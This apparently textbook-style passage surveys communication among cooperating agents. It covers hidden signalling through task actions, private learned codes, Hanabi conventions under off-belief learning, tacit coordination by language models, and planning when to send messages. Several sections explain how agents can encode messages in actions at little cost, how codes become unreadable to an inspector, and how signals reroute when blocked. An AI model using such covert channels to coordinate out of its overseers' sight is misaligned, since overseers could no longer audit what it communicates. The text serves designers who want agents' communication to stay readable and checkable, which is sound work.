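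where P(s′ | s) is the probability of s′ averaged over the actions that the agent takes in s. The logarithm is large when an action makes the next state much more likely than it would be on average, so that the observer can tell which action the agent took. This is a convex optimisation problem, which a computer can solve efficiently. The resulting curve C(V) is concave, which means that each further bit costs at least as much reward as the one before.

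The formula is simple to apply when two actions are equally good. Suppose a robot chooses at each step whether to stand on a left or a right square. Both squares give a reward of 1, every move succeeds, and the partner can see the robot. If the robot chooses each square half the time, P(s′ | s) is 0.5 and the logarithm is log₂(1/0.5) = 1, so the robot sends one bit per step without losing any reward. If noise put the robot on the wrong square one time in ten, the capacity would fall to 0.53 bits per step. If both actions led to the same square, the capacity would be zero, because the partner could not tell the actions apart.

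Now suppose that moves always succeed but the right square pays d less than the left. If the robot stands on the right a fraction q of the time, it loses qd per step and can send

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits per step. With q = 0.11, it sends half a bit and loses 0.11d. With q = 0.01, it sends 0.08 bits and loses 0.01d, so it gets almost twice as much information for each unit of lost reward. The first fractions of a bit are the cheapest. Even when the best action is unique, a team that benefits from extra information may gain by departing from it occasionally.

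Capacity describes very long messages, so Wu and colleagues tested shorter codes by training a neural encoder to hide messages in an agent's actions and a neural decoder to recover them from the states. In a ball-catching game with 27 states, three actions and no noise, the agent could earn 1.66 per step if it sent nothing, or 1.5 if it sent 0.2 bits per step without error. It could send at the same rate and earn 1.6 if the decoder was allowed to get one bit in 10,000 wrong. Adding noise to the game reduced how much the agent could send at the same reliability.

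The messages in these tests were random bits unrelated to the game. The experiment shows that actions can carry a message with little loss of performance, but the second agent had no task in which the message would help. The two agents also already shared a code, because the second had a decoder trained for that encoder.

### Physical coupling between trained robots

Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, tested whether messages help when robots can also influence each other physically. They trained pairs of simulated robots on three tasks in which one robot knows which of four targets is correct and the other has to act on that information. In the first task, a drone sees which sector holds the goal and a ground vehicle has to drive there. The two cannot physically affect each other. In the second, two robot arms grip a bar by friction and carry it to a target that only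 one of them can see. In the third, two humanoid robots carry a box by handles fixed to their bodies.

In two conditions, the informed robot could send one of four symbols (2 bits) at each decision. With an engineered sender, a script chose the symbol for the correct target, and the receiver learned to respond. With a learned sender, both robots started without a code and had to develop one by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to reward. In the other two conditions, the informed robot sent either nothing or a message without the 2-bit limit. Chauhan and Bera trained the robots 25 times in each condition, from different random starting points (seeds). The table gives the average success rate for each condition.

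| Task | Silence | Learned sender | Engineered sender | No 2-bit limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone and vehicle, no contact | 0.000 | 0.983 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Two arms, bar held by friction | 0.494 | 0.562 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Two humanoids, fixed handles | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The silent vehicle's zero success rate exaggerates the value of messages, because each step carried a small penalty and the vehicle learned to stand still. Chauhan and Bera therefore also scripted a vehicle that drove to one sector without any message. It succeeded 24.2% of the time, and they measure the benefit of messages against that rate.

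For the humanoids, messages added 0.001, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Chauhan and Bera attribute this to the handles, which let the uninformed humanoid feel through its own body where its partner is pulling, so a message adds nothing. The informed humanoid may instead steer the box while the other gives way, in which case little information has to pass between them. Removing the uninformed humanoid's sense of its own body would help to separate these explanations, but none of the reported runs does this.

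The most informative result came from the arms, where the researchers hid the bar's position, speed and tilt, as well as the partner's hand, from the uninformed arm. The engineered sender raised the success rate by 0.441 over silence. The learned sender raised it by 0.068, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.163, so the data do not show that it helped. Both senders had the same four symbols, so a lack of bandwidth cannot explain the 0.374 difference between them.

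Most seeds in this task ended near success or near failure, so few runs came close to the averages. In the middle half of the results, the success rate was 1 for the engineered sender, 0.482 for the learned sender and 0.368 for the silent pair. The silent pair's overall average of 0.494 is about twice the rate expected from guessing blindly among four targets. Either the informed arm can sometimes move the bar without much help, or the uninformed arm still gets some information from the forces on its own joints. Hiding the bar limits what the uninformed arm observes, but the arms still affect each other's movements, so the independence conditions do not hold.

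Better learning methods narrowed the gap but did not close it. The best method tried on the arms reached 0.691, which is 0.245 below the engineered sender. Giving the robots a shared evaluation of their actions during training did not help. With it, the learned sender reached 0.531 in a smaller set of 11 seeds.

#### Why the learned sender failed

The learned sender may have failed because its symbols could not express a useful code, because the robots found a code and then lost it, or because they never found one. To separate these causes, Chauhan and Bera started some runs with the final settings of robots trained with the engineered sender. In these runs, the receiver already responded to symbols, but the sender had not learned to choose them. These pairs reached 0.857, compared with 0.562 for pairs trained from scratch. They did better on 16 of the 25 seeds, worse on two and the same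 on seven.

So the robots could learn a code that worked with 2 bits, and they still had it at the end of training. Chauhan and Bera conclude that the hard part is discovering a code when neither robot has one. The sender gains nothing from using a symbol consistently until the receiver reacts to it, and the receiver can't learn anything from random symbols.

The size of the improvement is harder to interpret. The warm-started pairs inherited both arms' motor skills as well as the receiver's responses, and they had twice as much training in total. No comparison group trained from scratch for the same total time, so some of the gain may come from practice in carrying the bar. All the runs used one family of learning algorithms, and another kind of learner might discover a code more easily.

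#### Private codes

In the drone task, learned messages worked well, but codes from different seeds were not mutually intelligible. Chauhan and Bera paired the sender from one seed with the receiver from another, in all 600 possible combinations. These pairs succeeded 14.4% of the time, compared with 98% for robots trained together. The mismatched pairs also did worse than the scripted vehicle did without messages.

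The codes seem to have differed in more than which symbol stood for which sector, unlike those in the earlier cat-and-dog light example. When the researchers relabelled the symbols to translate between seeds, the best relabelling recovered only about 17% of the lost performance, and a deliberately scrambled one recovered about 9%. The symbols also carried about as much information about steering direction as about sectors, and a little about distance and elapsed time, which may be part of the reason. The messages were explicit and could all be logged, but a reader who knew one pair's code could not use it to understand another's. The cross-play test covered only the drone task, so it does not show whether codes learned by physically coupled robots would differ in the same way.

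#### Comparing the three tasks

Chauhan and Bera argue that physical coupling determines how useful a message is. The results fit this view. Compared with the best strategy tested without messages, the engineered sender added about 0.76 with no coupling, 0.44 with partial coupling and 0.001 with rigid coupling. But the tasks also differ in the robots' bodies, the distances, the time allowed and the definition of success, and any of these could also affect a message's usefulness.

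A better test would vary the coupling within one task. The arms allow this because a single setting controls whether the uninformed arm can observe the bar and its partner's hand. If that arm did well without messages when it could see them, and poorly when it could not, the difference would measure how much information passes through the bar. Chauhan and Bera built this setting but report results only with the view blocked.

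## Whether agents can be kept from signalling through actions

Few designers can choose a task in which signalling through actions is impossible or useless. In other tasks, they can hide the agents' actions from each other, restrict what the agents may do, or train the agents not to read conventions into a partner's behaviour.

### Hiding and restricting actions

Hiding agents' actions from each other doesn't prevent signalling if the effects of those actions stay visible. In the pursuit game of Grupen and colleagues, the pursuers could observe only positions and headings, yet they learned to catch an evader that moved twice as fast as they did. Grupen and colleagues estimate that the pursuers exchanged up to 0.375 bits per step on average through their positions, compared with at most 0.15 for pursuers using other methods. The estimate measures how strongly one pursuer's position influences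 another's behaviour. Since every pursuer could see the evader, they were probably learning about each other's next moves rather than about the world. A designer could hide the positions too, but the pursuers would then struggle to surround the evader.

Restricting which actions agents may take removes some of the codes they could use to signal. If a robot can stand on either of two equally good squares, requiring it to take the left one stops it from using that choice to send one bit per step. But it doesn't remove the information in sensible behaviour. Suppose a robot must turn back whenever its corridor is blocked. A partner who knows this rule and sees the robot turn back learns that the corridor is blocked, even though the robot had no choice. Only actions that don't depend on a robot's observations reveal nothing about those observations, and a robot limited to such actions would be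 of little use.

### Off-belief learning

Another approach leaves the actions visible and changes what partners infer from them. In off-belief learning, the 2021 training method of Hu and colleagues, a designer first picks a base policy π₀, such as choosing legal actions at random. Training then produces a new policy, π₁, as follows:

1. The agent takes its local history τⁱ and works out how likely each full history τ is, assuming that every player has followed π₀ so far. This gives the belief B₀(τ | τⁱ).
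2. For each action a, it estimates the total reward if it takes a now and everyone follows π₁ from then on.
3. It favours the actions with the highest estimates.

In symbols, the estimate and the resulting policy are

Q(a | τⁱ) = Σ_τ B₀(τ | τⁱ) × [ R(s, a) + E V₁(τ′) ]

π₁(a | τⁱ) = exp(Q(a | τⁱ)/T) / Σ_b exp(Q(b | τⁱ)/T)

where V₁(τ′) is the value of following π₁ from the next history τ′. The temperature T controls how much randomness remains. As it approaches zero, the agent always takes the best action.

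The definition of π₁ refers to π₁ itself, but it has only one solution. At the last step there is no future, so the estimates depend only on π₀ and the rules. Each earlier step then depends only on later steps that are already settled. Ordinary self-play, in which agents learn by playing with copies of themselves, lacks this single solution because each agent's beliefs depend on the policy that the team is still learning. As a result, any code that the copies happen to share can sustain itself.

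Because large games have too many histories to list, Hu and colleagues train a neural network to estimate the hidden part of the game as if π₀ had chosen all past actions. During training, the agent samples a possible state from this network, simulates its own action and its partner's reply, and learns from the result.

In the earlier game with the cat, the dog and the light, Bob learns nothing from the light under a random base policy, so Alice does best by removing the barrier. If she also assumed that Bob would act at random in the *future*, she would end the game, since a random partner would not use what he saw. Hu and colleagues trained ten pairs with each method and then mixed the partners. Off-belief agents at the first level scored 5 with every partner, while self-play agents scored 10 in about half the pairings and −10 in the rest.

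Hu and colleagues prove that if the base policy ignores private information, π₁ approaches an optimal grounded policy as T approaches zero. Such a policy is the best one for agents that draw no conclusions from a partner's choice of action. But these agents can still act to reveal facts, as Alice does when she removes the barrier, so off-belief learning does not confine information to messages. With a random base policy, it also makes the light, the game's only explicit channel, useless.

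A different base policy might keep the messages and discourage the other signals. Suppose the base policy uses the light truthfully, on for a cat and off for a dog, and chooses everything else without regard to the pet. Bob then believes the light, and Alice earns 10 by using it, so she has no reason to remove the barrier. The designer wrote the code down, so an inspector can know it too. Hu and colleagues report no experiment of this kind. If messages were slow or could carry little information, the agents could still gain by revealing facts through their actions.

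The uniqueness proof covers only games in which players take turns. For simultaneous moves, Hu and colleagues suggest putting the moves in sequence without letting the later player see the earlier move. This makes the policy unique but not always good. For example, the two robots that must choose between two equally good corners would meet only half the time if the second to move assumed that the first had chosen at random. The second would then have no reason to prefer either corner and would also choose at random.

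### Scores in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues also tested the method on two-player Hanabi, the card game in which players cannot see their own cards. Each player holds five cards from a deck of 50. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared tokens to give a hint that identifies all the partner's cards of one colour or rank. Discarding a card recovers a token. A team loses one of its three lives when it plays a card that does not fit the piles on the table, and it scores zero if it loses all three. Otherwise it scores one point for each card played correctly, up to 25. Hints work much like explicit messages but use up tokens. Plays and discards are task actions that the partner can see, so they can carry implicit signals.

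To reach a second level, the agent repeats the training with the first-level policy as its base. It now interprets its partner's past actions as those of a first-level player, who tends to hint at useful cards. The third level uses the second as its base, and so on. The table gives average scores from 2021. The last column shows each agent's score when paired with a program trained to imitate human games.

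| Training method | With a partner from the same run | With a partner from a separate run | With the imitation of human play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play (a method called SAD) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

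Other-Play is a training method that stops agents from building conventions on interchangeable labels, such as colours. The SAD agents used a different network design, so their scores are not strictly comparable with the other agents' scores.

Level 1 scores about three points less than the best self-play result, which is a rough estimate of how much playing Hanabi without conventions lowers the score. It already knew the colour and rank of more than 60% of the cards it played. Level 2 recovers most of the lost points by inferring more from its partner's choices, so a designer who wants no conventions has to stop at level 1.

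The separate runs in these tests used the same code with different random seeds. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) asked whether such tests predict how well agents from different programs would cooperate. They trained Other-Play agents on another cooperative game, Yokai, using 11 versions of the program that produced competent players. Partners from different versions averaged 4.85 points and partners from the same version averaged 4.89, a difference that could easily be chance. Nobody has repeated the test with off-belief learning, which also uses a learned belief network that separate programmers could implement differently.

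### Measuring what players read into a choice

A score does not show how much a player infers from its partner's choices. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, propose a measure based on how often cards fail. For each card played, they calculate the probability that it would fail given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. Suppose hints have shown a player that a card is red or blue and not a 1, and have shown nothing about the player's other cards. The red pile has reached 1 and the blue pile 3. If eight unseen cards match the description and three of them would fit, the literal failure probability is 5/8, or 62.5%. The convention gap is then

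gap = average literal failure probability − actual failure rate

If such plays failed only 10% of the time, the gap would be 52.5 percentage points.

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap is zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only the record of the game, and the partner's choices reveal nothing about the hidden cards beyond their literal content. In two million simulated plays that met these conditions, the gap was −0.01 points. If the first two conditions hold, a nonzero gap is therefore evidence that the partner's choices revealed more than their literal content. It does not prove that the players share a convention, because a partner who tends to hint at playable cards also produces a positive gap. A gap of zero doesn't rule out signalling either, because a player who plays only cards that are certain to fit always has a gap of zero, and positive and negative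 gaps in different situations can cancel out.

The measure puts people and off-belief agents on one scale:

| Players | Average literal failure probability | Actual failure rate | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.6 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.4 |
| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.9 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.9 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.7 |
| People | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |

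The human figures come from 425 games on a website whose community publishes and teaches a system of conventions, so they describe trained players rather than people in general. A larger gap does not mean better play. Level 5 averages about 24 points, while these players average 18.5.

Level 1 could have its small positive gap without inferring anything from hints beyond their literal content. Its partner hints at useful cards, so the hinted cards are safer than the hints literally imply, whether or not the player realises it. Random hints also reveal a little about the hand. A hint must point to at least one card, so the number of legal hints, and therefore the probability of each one, depends on the hand. Fukushima and colleagues found gaps of 0.1 to 0.5 points with partners who hinted at random.

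#### Which situations carry the gap

Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, broke these gaps down by situation. At level 5, three-quarters of the gap comes from cases where a player plays a card immediately after their partner names its colour. A colour hint doesn't give the card's rank, so if agents took it literally, these plays would fail 41.1% of the time, but they fail only 0.8% of the time. The agents treat a colour hint as an instruction to play the card, much as in the Hanabi convention described earlier. People have almost the same gap in this situation, at 40.9 points compared with the agents' 40.3.

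People differ most from the agents when a hint points to one card and the player responds by playing another. After such a colour hint, the human gap is 61.3 points, compared with 13.7 for level 5, which seldom makes such plays. In the clearest cases, people played a card that no hint had pointed to. Based on the hints' literal meaning alone, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did. The website's community teaches a convention that works this way, called the finesse. Fukushima and Puphal found the same pattern in a second collection of games from the same website.

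These are mostly extra meanings in hints, which are messages. The closest evidence about task actions comes from cards that no hint had pointed to, which players mostly played after their partner had played or discarded a card. For these cards, the gap was 29.4 points for people and 24.0 for level 5. The partner's play or discard may have been a signal, but so may the decision not to give a warning hint, and the measure cannot separate the two.

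Looking only at the move that follows a hint would miss much of this. Level 5's gap was largest, at 62.2 points, on cards that it knew only by colour and had held for at least one more turn before playing. Across stages of the game, the gap was largest in the middle, at 36.7 points for level 5 and 39.2 for people.

Training one agent to ignore conventions doesn't stop its partner from relying on them. A level-5 agent's plays failed 13.3% of the time after a colour hint from a level-1 partner, compared with about 1% when its partner was also level 5. The mixed pair scored 19.33, while two level-1 agents scored 21.09.

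### Removing signals one at a time

Fukushima and Puphal also blocked some of these responses in level-5 agents. Whenever an agent was about to play a card in a chosen situation, the program removed that option and the agent took its next-best action. They replayed the same 1,000 decks under each condition. Because any frequent interruption lowers the score, they compared the results with those from blocking plays at random.

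Blocking the immediate response to a colour hint lowered the average score from 24.10 to 22.07. The hint kept its extra meaning, though, and the agents made many of the blocked plays a turn later. Plays of cards hinted earlier rose from 34% to 66% of the total, and their gap rose from 6.4 to 17.5 points with no increase in failures. When the program prevented the agents from ever playing a card they knew only from colour hints, the score fell by 5.77 points and the overall gap shrank to 3.5.

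The researchers then divided the plays into narrower situations and blocked the eight that contributed most to the gap.

| Situations blocked | Points lost | Gap that remained |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21.3 |
| The largest contributor only | 0.39 | 18.9 |
| The second largest only | 0.36 | 19.0 |
| The two largest together | 1.11 | 15.9 |
| Each of the eight separately, losses added up | 0.77 | – |
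| All eight together | 1.84 | 14.3 |

Most of the 0.39-point loss came from interruption, since random blocking at the same rate lowered the score by 0.27 points. Blocking all eight situations together lowered it by 1.08 points more than the sum of the separate losses (95% interval 0.72 to 1.47). Fukushima and Puphal attribute this extra loss to rerouting. When the program blocks one situation, the agents use the hint's meaning in another, and blocking several at once leaves them fewer situations in which to use it. The agents' plays support this explanation. The share of plays in which they waited a turn and then played a card known only by colour rose from 1.5% to 5.9% with the largest contributor blocked, and to 16.3% with all eight blocked.

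Removing signals one at a time could therefore mislead a designer, because each removal may lower the score so little that the agents seem not to depend on signalling, while the same information gets through in another way. It is safer to block likely substitutes together and to measure both the score and how much information still passes. Even with all eight situations blocked, two-thirds of the gap remained.

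Some of the extra points lost under joint blocking may be due to ordinary disruption, because the joint blocks interrupted play more often than the random blocks ever did. The agents also weren't retrained. With more training they might recover some of the lost points, perhaps by finding new signals. The experiments cover one game and mostly one trained agent, and they blocked responses to hints rather than signals sent by moving objects. The same substitution could happen with physical signals, but these results don't show that it does.

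### Coordination with no signal

Even if a designer closed every route except messages, the agents could still match their choices through Schelling's focal points, which are options that stand out, such as a street corner with a landmark. If two people each pick a number from 1 to 100 at random, they have a 1% chance of matching. Many people who are trying to match succeed by choosing 1, 50 or 100.

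In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can coordinate without communicating. They used 28 questions from Bardsley and colleagues' experiment with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question offers a short list, such as five times of the week or five prizes. Players either pick an option for themselves, guess what a partner would pick, or try to choose the same option as a partner. The study covers more than 20 models, but the main results come from seven open ones: three Llama, two Qwen and two GPT-oss. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three orders.

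If mⱼ of n players choose option j, the probability that two randomly selected players match is

CI = Σⱼ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Aharon and colleagues multiply the probability that two players choose the same option by the number of options. Random choice gives a score of about 1, and perfect agreement on five options gives 5. The table shows each model family's average score when players were trying to match. With the cultural prompt, the models were told that they and their partner came from the city in question.

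| Questions | People | Llama | Qwen | Llama, cultural prompt | Qwen, cultural prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

Models from one family agreed with each other more often than models from a mixture of families. All seven models pooled together stayed competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Agents built on the same model may therefore coordinate more without messages than agents from different developers.

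The models often favoured different options from people. Asked to match a partner on one of five prizes, people mostly chose money and scored 4.33, so two of them would match about 87% of the time. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, or about 54%. Mixing GPT-oss-120B's answers with people's lowered agreement, compared with people alone, by 0.54 on the Amsterdam questions and 0.87 on the Nottingham ones.

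More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-oss-120B often reasoned at length and then chose the first option in the list. Choosing the first option would work perfectly if partners saw the list in the same order, but it fails when the orders differ, as they could here. A designer can remove that focal point by shuffling the options separately for each agent.

The models also did well when the players' interests partly conflicted. In a game called the Bargaining Table, two players separately decide which of them should get each disk on a board. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. A person and GPT-oss-120B together earned about 61 points, compared with about 51 for two people. Aharon and colleagues also asked models to predict where missing hikers had gone, but that tests whether a model can guess a person's behaviour, not whether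 two agents can match each other's choices.

### What "only through messages" can require

A rule about channels cannot prevent tacit coordination, because tacit coordination doesn't use a channel. Using different models, or labelling the options differently for each agent, would make it less likely, but the same choice could still stand out to two agents.

One reply is that it may be enough to require that *private* information pass only through messages. Two robots that both go to the corner with a landmark rely on something they both already know, and neither learns what the other has observed. An engineer could test this by changing what robot 1 has privately observed while keeping its messages the same. If robot 2 then behaves differently, information has reached it by another route. Robots that use the landmark pass this test, but Alice and Bob fail it when Alice removes the barrier,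 because Bob's guess changes with the animal even though she has sent no message. Under this weaker requirement, however, the log will not show why the robots chose the same corner.

Agents can also develop a shared code without agreeing on one. Agents trained by off-belief learning in separate runs never meet during training, yet at levels 2 to 4 they score almost as well together as with partners from their own run. Since agents at these levels read more into each other's choices than level 1 agents do, they must have arrived at largely the same conventions independently. They shared a training method and a base policy, and two copies of one language model have at least as much in common. The engineer's test would detect such a code in the agents' movements but not in their choice or wording of messages, because keeping the messages the same also preserves any meaning hidden in them.

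## Planning what to say and when to say it

If agents may share private information only through messages, the designer has to decide which messages they send and when. Messages usually take resources to send, so a plan for the team has to cover messages as well as actions, instead of having agents send everything at every step.

### Adding messages to the model

Goldman and Zilberstein add two parts to the Dec-POMDP. The first is an alphabet Σ of possible messages, including a null message for an agent that sends nothing. The second is a cost for each message, which is zero for the null message. They call the result a Dec-POMDP with communication, or Dec-POMDP-Com. Each agent now needs two policies:

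action policy: (own observations, messages received) → task action

sending policy: (own observations, messages received) → message

The team wants the pair of policies for each agent that maximises expected reward after subtracting the cost of messages.

David Pynadath and Milind Tambe published a similar model in 2002, the communicative multiagent team decision problem. It also gives the team a single reward, which sending messages can reduce. Goldman and Zilberstein note that the model came without an algorithm for finding policies. Oliehoek and colleagues point out that a team without communication is the special case in which messages carry an infinite penalty.

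In the meeting problem, one time step works as follows:

1. Each robot's action policy picks a move, and both robots try to move.
2. Each robot observes the square it is now on.
3. Each robot's sending policy picks a message, which may be the null message.
4. The messages arrive immediately, the team pays for them, and the robots can use them to choose their next moves.

Goldman and Zilberstein mostly analyse joint exchanges, in which both robots send their observations whenever either one starts an exchange, and the team incurs one communication penalty. Both robots then know the full state and can discard the earlier history. If each robot's transitions and observations are independent of the other's, a robot between exchanges needs to remember only the last state they shared, its own current square and the time.

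### When reporting observations is enough

Agents could send many things besides observations, such as orders, promises or private codes. Goldman and Zilberstein prove that, under certain assumptions, none of these improves on plain reports of observations. Once the robots have exchanged their current squares, they know the whole state, so neither earlier observations nor any other message would add useful information about it. They also gain nothing by sending less, because the penalty for sending a message doesn't depend on its length.

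This is good news for a designer who wants readable messages, because requiring plain reports then costs the team nothing. But the proof needs three assumptions:

- The agents' observations together determine the state.
- Every message other than the null message costs the same.
- Exchanges are mutual, immediate and accurate.

Two robots that each sense only their own column violate the first assumption. Their latest readings don't show which row either robot is in, but their earlier moves and readings may give some information about the rows. To reach the same belief as a single agent with all their information, they have to share their moves and readings since the last exchange.

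If longer messages take more resources to send, robots may do better by sending less than a full observation. Goldman and Zilberstein give the examples of sending only one coordinate, or the distance to a place both robots know. Such a message can still be readable, but an inspector needs to know what it leaves out.

### Why messages don't make planning easier

Messages can make coordination easier while the agents act, but in the worst case they don't make it easier to find the best plan.

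| Team | Difficulty of finding the best plan |
|---|---|
| No messages | NEXP-complete |
| Messages with a cost | NEXP-complete |
| Free and complete sharing | PSPACE-complete, as for a single-agent POMDP |
| Free and complete sharing, where the pooled observations determine the state | P-complete |
| Messages with a cost, where the pooled observations determine the state and transitions and observations are independent | NP-complete |

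A P-complete problem takes time that grows only polynomially with its size. PSPACE-complete problems need only a polynomial amount of memory but may take exponential time. Researchers generally believe that NEXP-complete problems take doubly exponential time, so even small increases in size can make them impractical to solve.

Sharing without penalty helps because the planner can treat the team as one agent with one history. Penalizing messages removes this advantage, because the penalty may be so high that the best team never sends a message. A planner that could solve every problem with penalized messages could therefore also solve every problem without messages.

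Designers can avoid some of this difficulty by fixing part of the plan themselves. *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs* includes a method in which people supply the robots' local plans and an algorithm computes only when to exchange information. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but the result depends on how good the supplied plans are.

#### Rewriting messages as actions

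Goldman and Zilberstein also show that a problem with direct messages can be rewritten as one with only indirect communication, in which agents inform each other through their actions. They add one bit to the state to show whether the agents are acting or communicating. When the bit is 1, each agent's action is to report its observation. The reports change only the bit, which returns to 0, and each agent then observes what the other reported. Their proof assumes that all messages carry the same penalty and that agents report their observations.

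Mathematically, a message is an action that affects only what another agent observes, so a planner handles it like any other action. Suppose a designer gives a planner a radio and a movable crate. If both can carry the same information and using them would reduce the reward equally, the planner's objective doesn't favour the radio. To make agents coordinate only through messages, the designer has to restrict the model or penalise the alternatives.

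The distinction still matters to an engineer, who can block a separate radio channel without changing the task. The rewriting preserves the value of the team's policies but does not keep the channel separate.

### What a message is worth

The value of sending a message is

gain = expected value with the message − expected value without it − cost

In the earlier one-step puzzle, two robots start on random squares and score 1 if they meet. Without messages, each robot goes to the bottom left unless it starts at the top right, where it stays. Suppose that exchanging messages guarantees that they meet but subtracts 0.3 from their score.

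| Robot 1 starts at | Value with an exchange | Value without | Cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top right | 1 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Any other square | 1 | 0.75 | 0.3 | −0.05 |

Robot 1 should therefore start an exchange only from the top right. If robot 2 follows the same rule, they exchange information whenever at least one of them starts there, which happens with probability 7/16. If neither starts there, both can reach the bottom left, so the robots meet either way. The team's value is 1 − 0.3 × 7/16, or about 0.87, compared with 0.7 if they always exchange information and 0.625 if they never do.

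The calculation can mislead a robot that ignores its partner's sending policy. If an exchange lowers the score by only 0.2, the estimated gain from starting one on any square other than the top right becomes 0.05, so both robots would always start an exchange. The team would then score 0.8, while exchanging only when a robot is at the top right would give about 0.91. Robot 1's estimate is too high because it is calculated on the assumption that robot 2 will stay silent. The plan fails only when robot 2 is at the top right, and in that case robot 2 would start the exchange itself.

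#### Looking one step ahead

Agents that plan only one step ahead can also send too little or too early. Suppose one of two corridors is blocked, and robot 2 must choose between them at step 2. The open corridor leads to a reward of 1 several steps later, and the blocked one leads to no reward. Robot 2 will take the left corridor unless it hears otherwise, and each message subtracts 0.2 from the reward. At step 1, robot 1 gets a reading that indicates an 80% chance that the left corridor is blocked. At step 2, just before robot 2 chooses, robot 1 will see for certain which corridor is blocked.

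| What robot 1 does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Never sends | 0.2 |
| Sends a warning at step 1 and nothing more | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 |
| Sends a warning at step 1 and corrects it if it was wrong | 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 |
| Waits, then sends a warning only if the left corridor is blocked | 1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.84 |

A rule that counts only the next step's reward never sends a message, because the reward comes later. A rule that counts later rewards but compares only sending now with never sending will send at step 1, because sending now is worth 0.6 and never sending is worth 0.2. This second rule leaves out the option of waiting for better information.

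#### A rule tested in simulation

Planners that run while the agents act often have to use a simple rule. Gasparini, Norman and Kollingbaum, in *Observation-Based Multi-Agent Planning with Communication*, have each agent list the joint histories that are possible given its own observations. The agent then estimates the value of an exchange as

V_c = −R_c + Σₖ pₖ maxₐ Q(bₖ, a)

where R_c is the cost of an exchange, pₖ is the probability of joint history k, bₖ is the belief the team would hold if that history were the true one, and Q estimates the long-term value of joint action a. The maximum is inside the sum because, after an exchange, the team can choose the best joint action for the history that actually occurred. The agent starts an exchange if V_c is at least as high as its estimate of the value without one.

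Gasparini and colleagues acknowledge that the formula counts what the agent would learn but not what its partners would learn from it. An agent with important news and nothing to learn might therefore stay silent. Their estimate of Q also assumes that the agents will soon be able to see the full state at no cost, so it can underestimate the value of information.

They tested the rule over 100 steps in several simulated tasks. In the tiger problem, two agents choose between a door hiding a tiger and one hiding treasure, and can listen for the tiger before opening one. The table gives average rewards after subtracting the penalty for messages, with the average number of exchanges in brackets.

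| Task | Free exchanges | Exchanges with a cost | No exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger problem (cost 5) | 207.3 (36.3) | −6.7 (7.6) | −128.8 |
| Meeting on a 3 × 3 grid (cost 0.1) | 25.3 (68.3) | 21.7 (0.6) | 21.5 |
| Mars rovers (cost 2) | 284.6 (30.9) | 222.6 (15.9) | 141.9 |

The agents sent fewer messages when the penalty for sending them was higher, as they should. On the grid, though, a penalty of 0.1 stopped almost all messages and did not clearly improve their score. Under a rival planner, agents send a message whenever they observe something unexpected, regardless of the penalty. They made 32.2 exchanges and scored 22.2. Other planners use messages mainly to make sure that the agents' choices match.

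### What to put in a message

When the penalty for a message depends on its length, the choice of what to say affects the team's net score. Suppose that only robot 1 can send in the one-step puzzle. Reporting its square takes two bits and, as before, gives the team a score of 0.75. Robot 1 could instead name one of two meeting places, the bottom left or the top right. It can always reach at least one of them, and robot 2 can reach the named place from three of the four squares. The team still scores 0.75, but the message takes only one bit. With a penalty of 0.05 per bit, the team's net score is 0.70 if robot 1 names a meeting place, 0.65 if it reports its square, and 0.625 if it stays silent.

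The shorter message, "Meet at the top right," is less informative to an inspector. It doesn't reveal where robot 1 was, so the inspector can't use it to check the robot's position sensor.

| Content | Advantage | Drawback | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation: "I am at the top left" | The receiver can combine it with what it knows | May be long, and the agents may still choose different plans | Whether it matches the sender's sensors |
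| Suggested joint action: "Let's both go to the top right" | Short, and settles which plan to follow | The receiver may know a reason against it that the sender doesn't | Whether both agents complied |
| Intended plan: "I will go to the top right and wait" | Lets the receiver plan around the sender | Becomes false if the sender changes its plan | Whether the sender did what it announced |

Goldman and Zilberstein describe commitments as limits on the sender's future behaviour and instructions as limits on the receiver's. Either may simplify planning, but their proof does not guarantee that a language without observations can achieve the best value.

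#### Intention messages and learned messages

*Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh, 2025) compared messages based on plans with messages that agents learned to use from scratch. Two simulated agents had to occupy different goals on a grid, and each could see only objects within two squares. In one version, each agent learned to send a single bit. In the other, a neural network predicted the agent's next three steps, and a second network compressed them into a message. The table gives the success rates.

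| Grid | No messages | Learned messages | Intention messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.0% | 30.8% | 99.9% |
| 15 × 15 | 0.0% | 12.2% | 96.5% |

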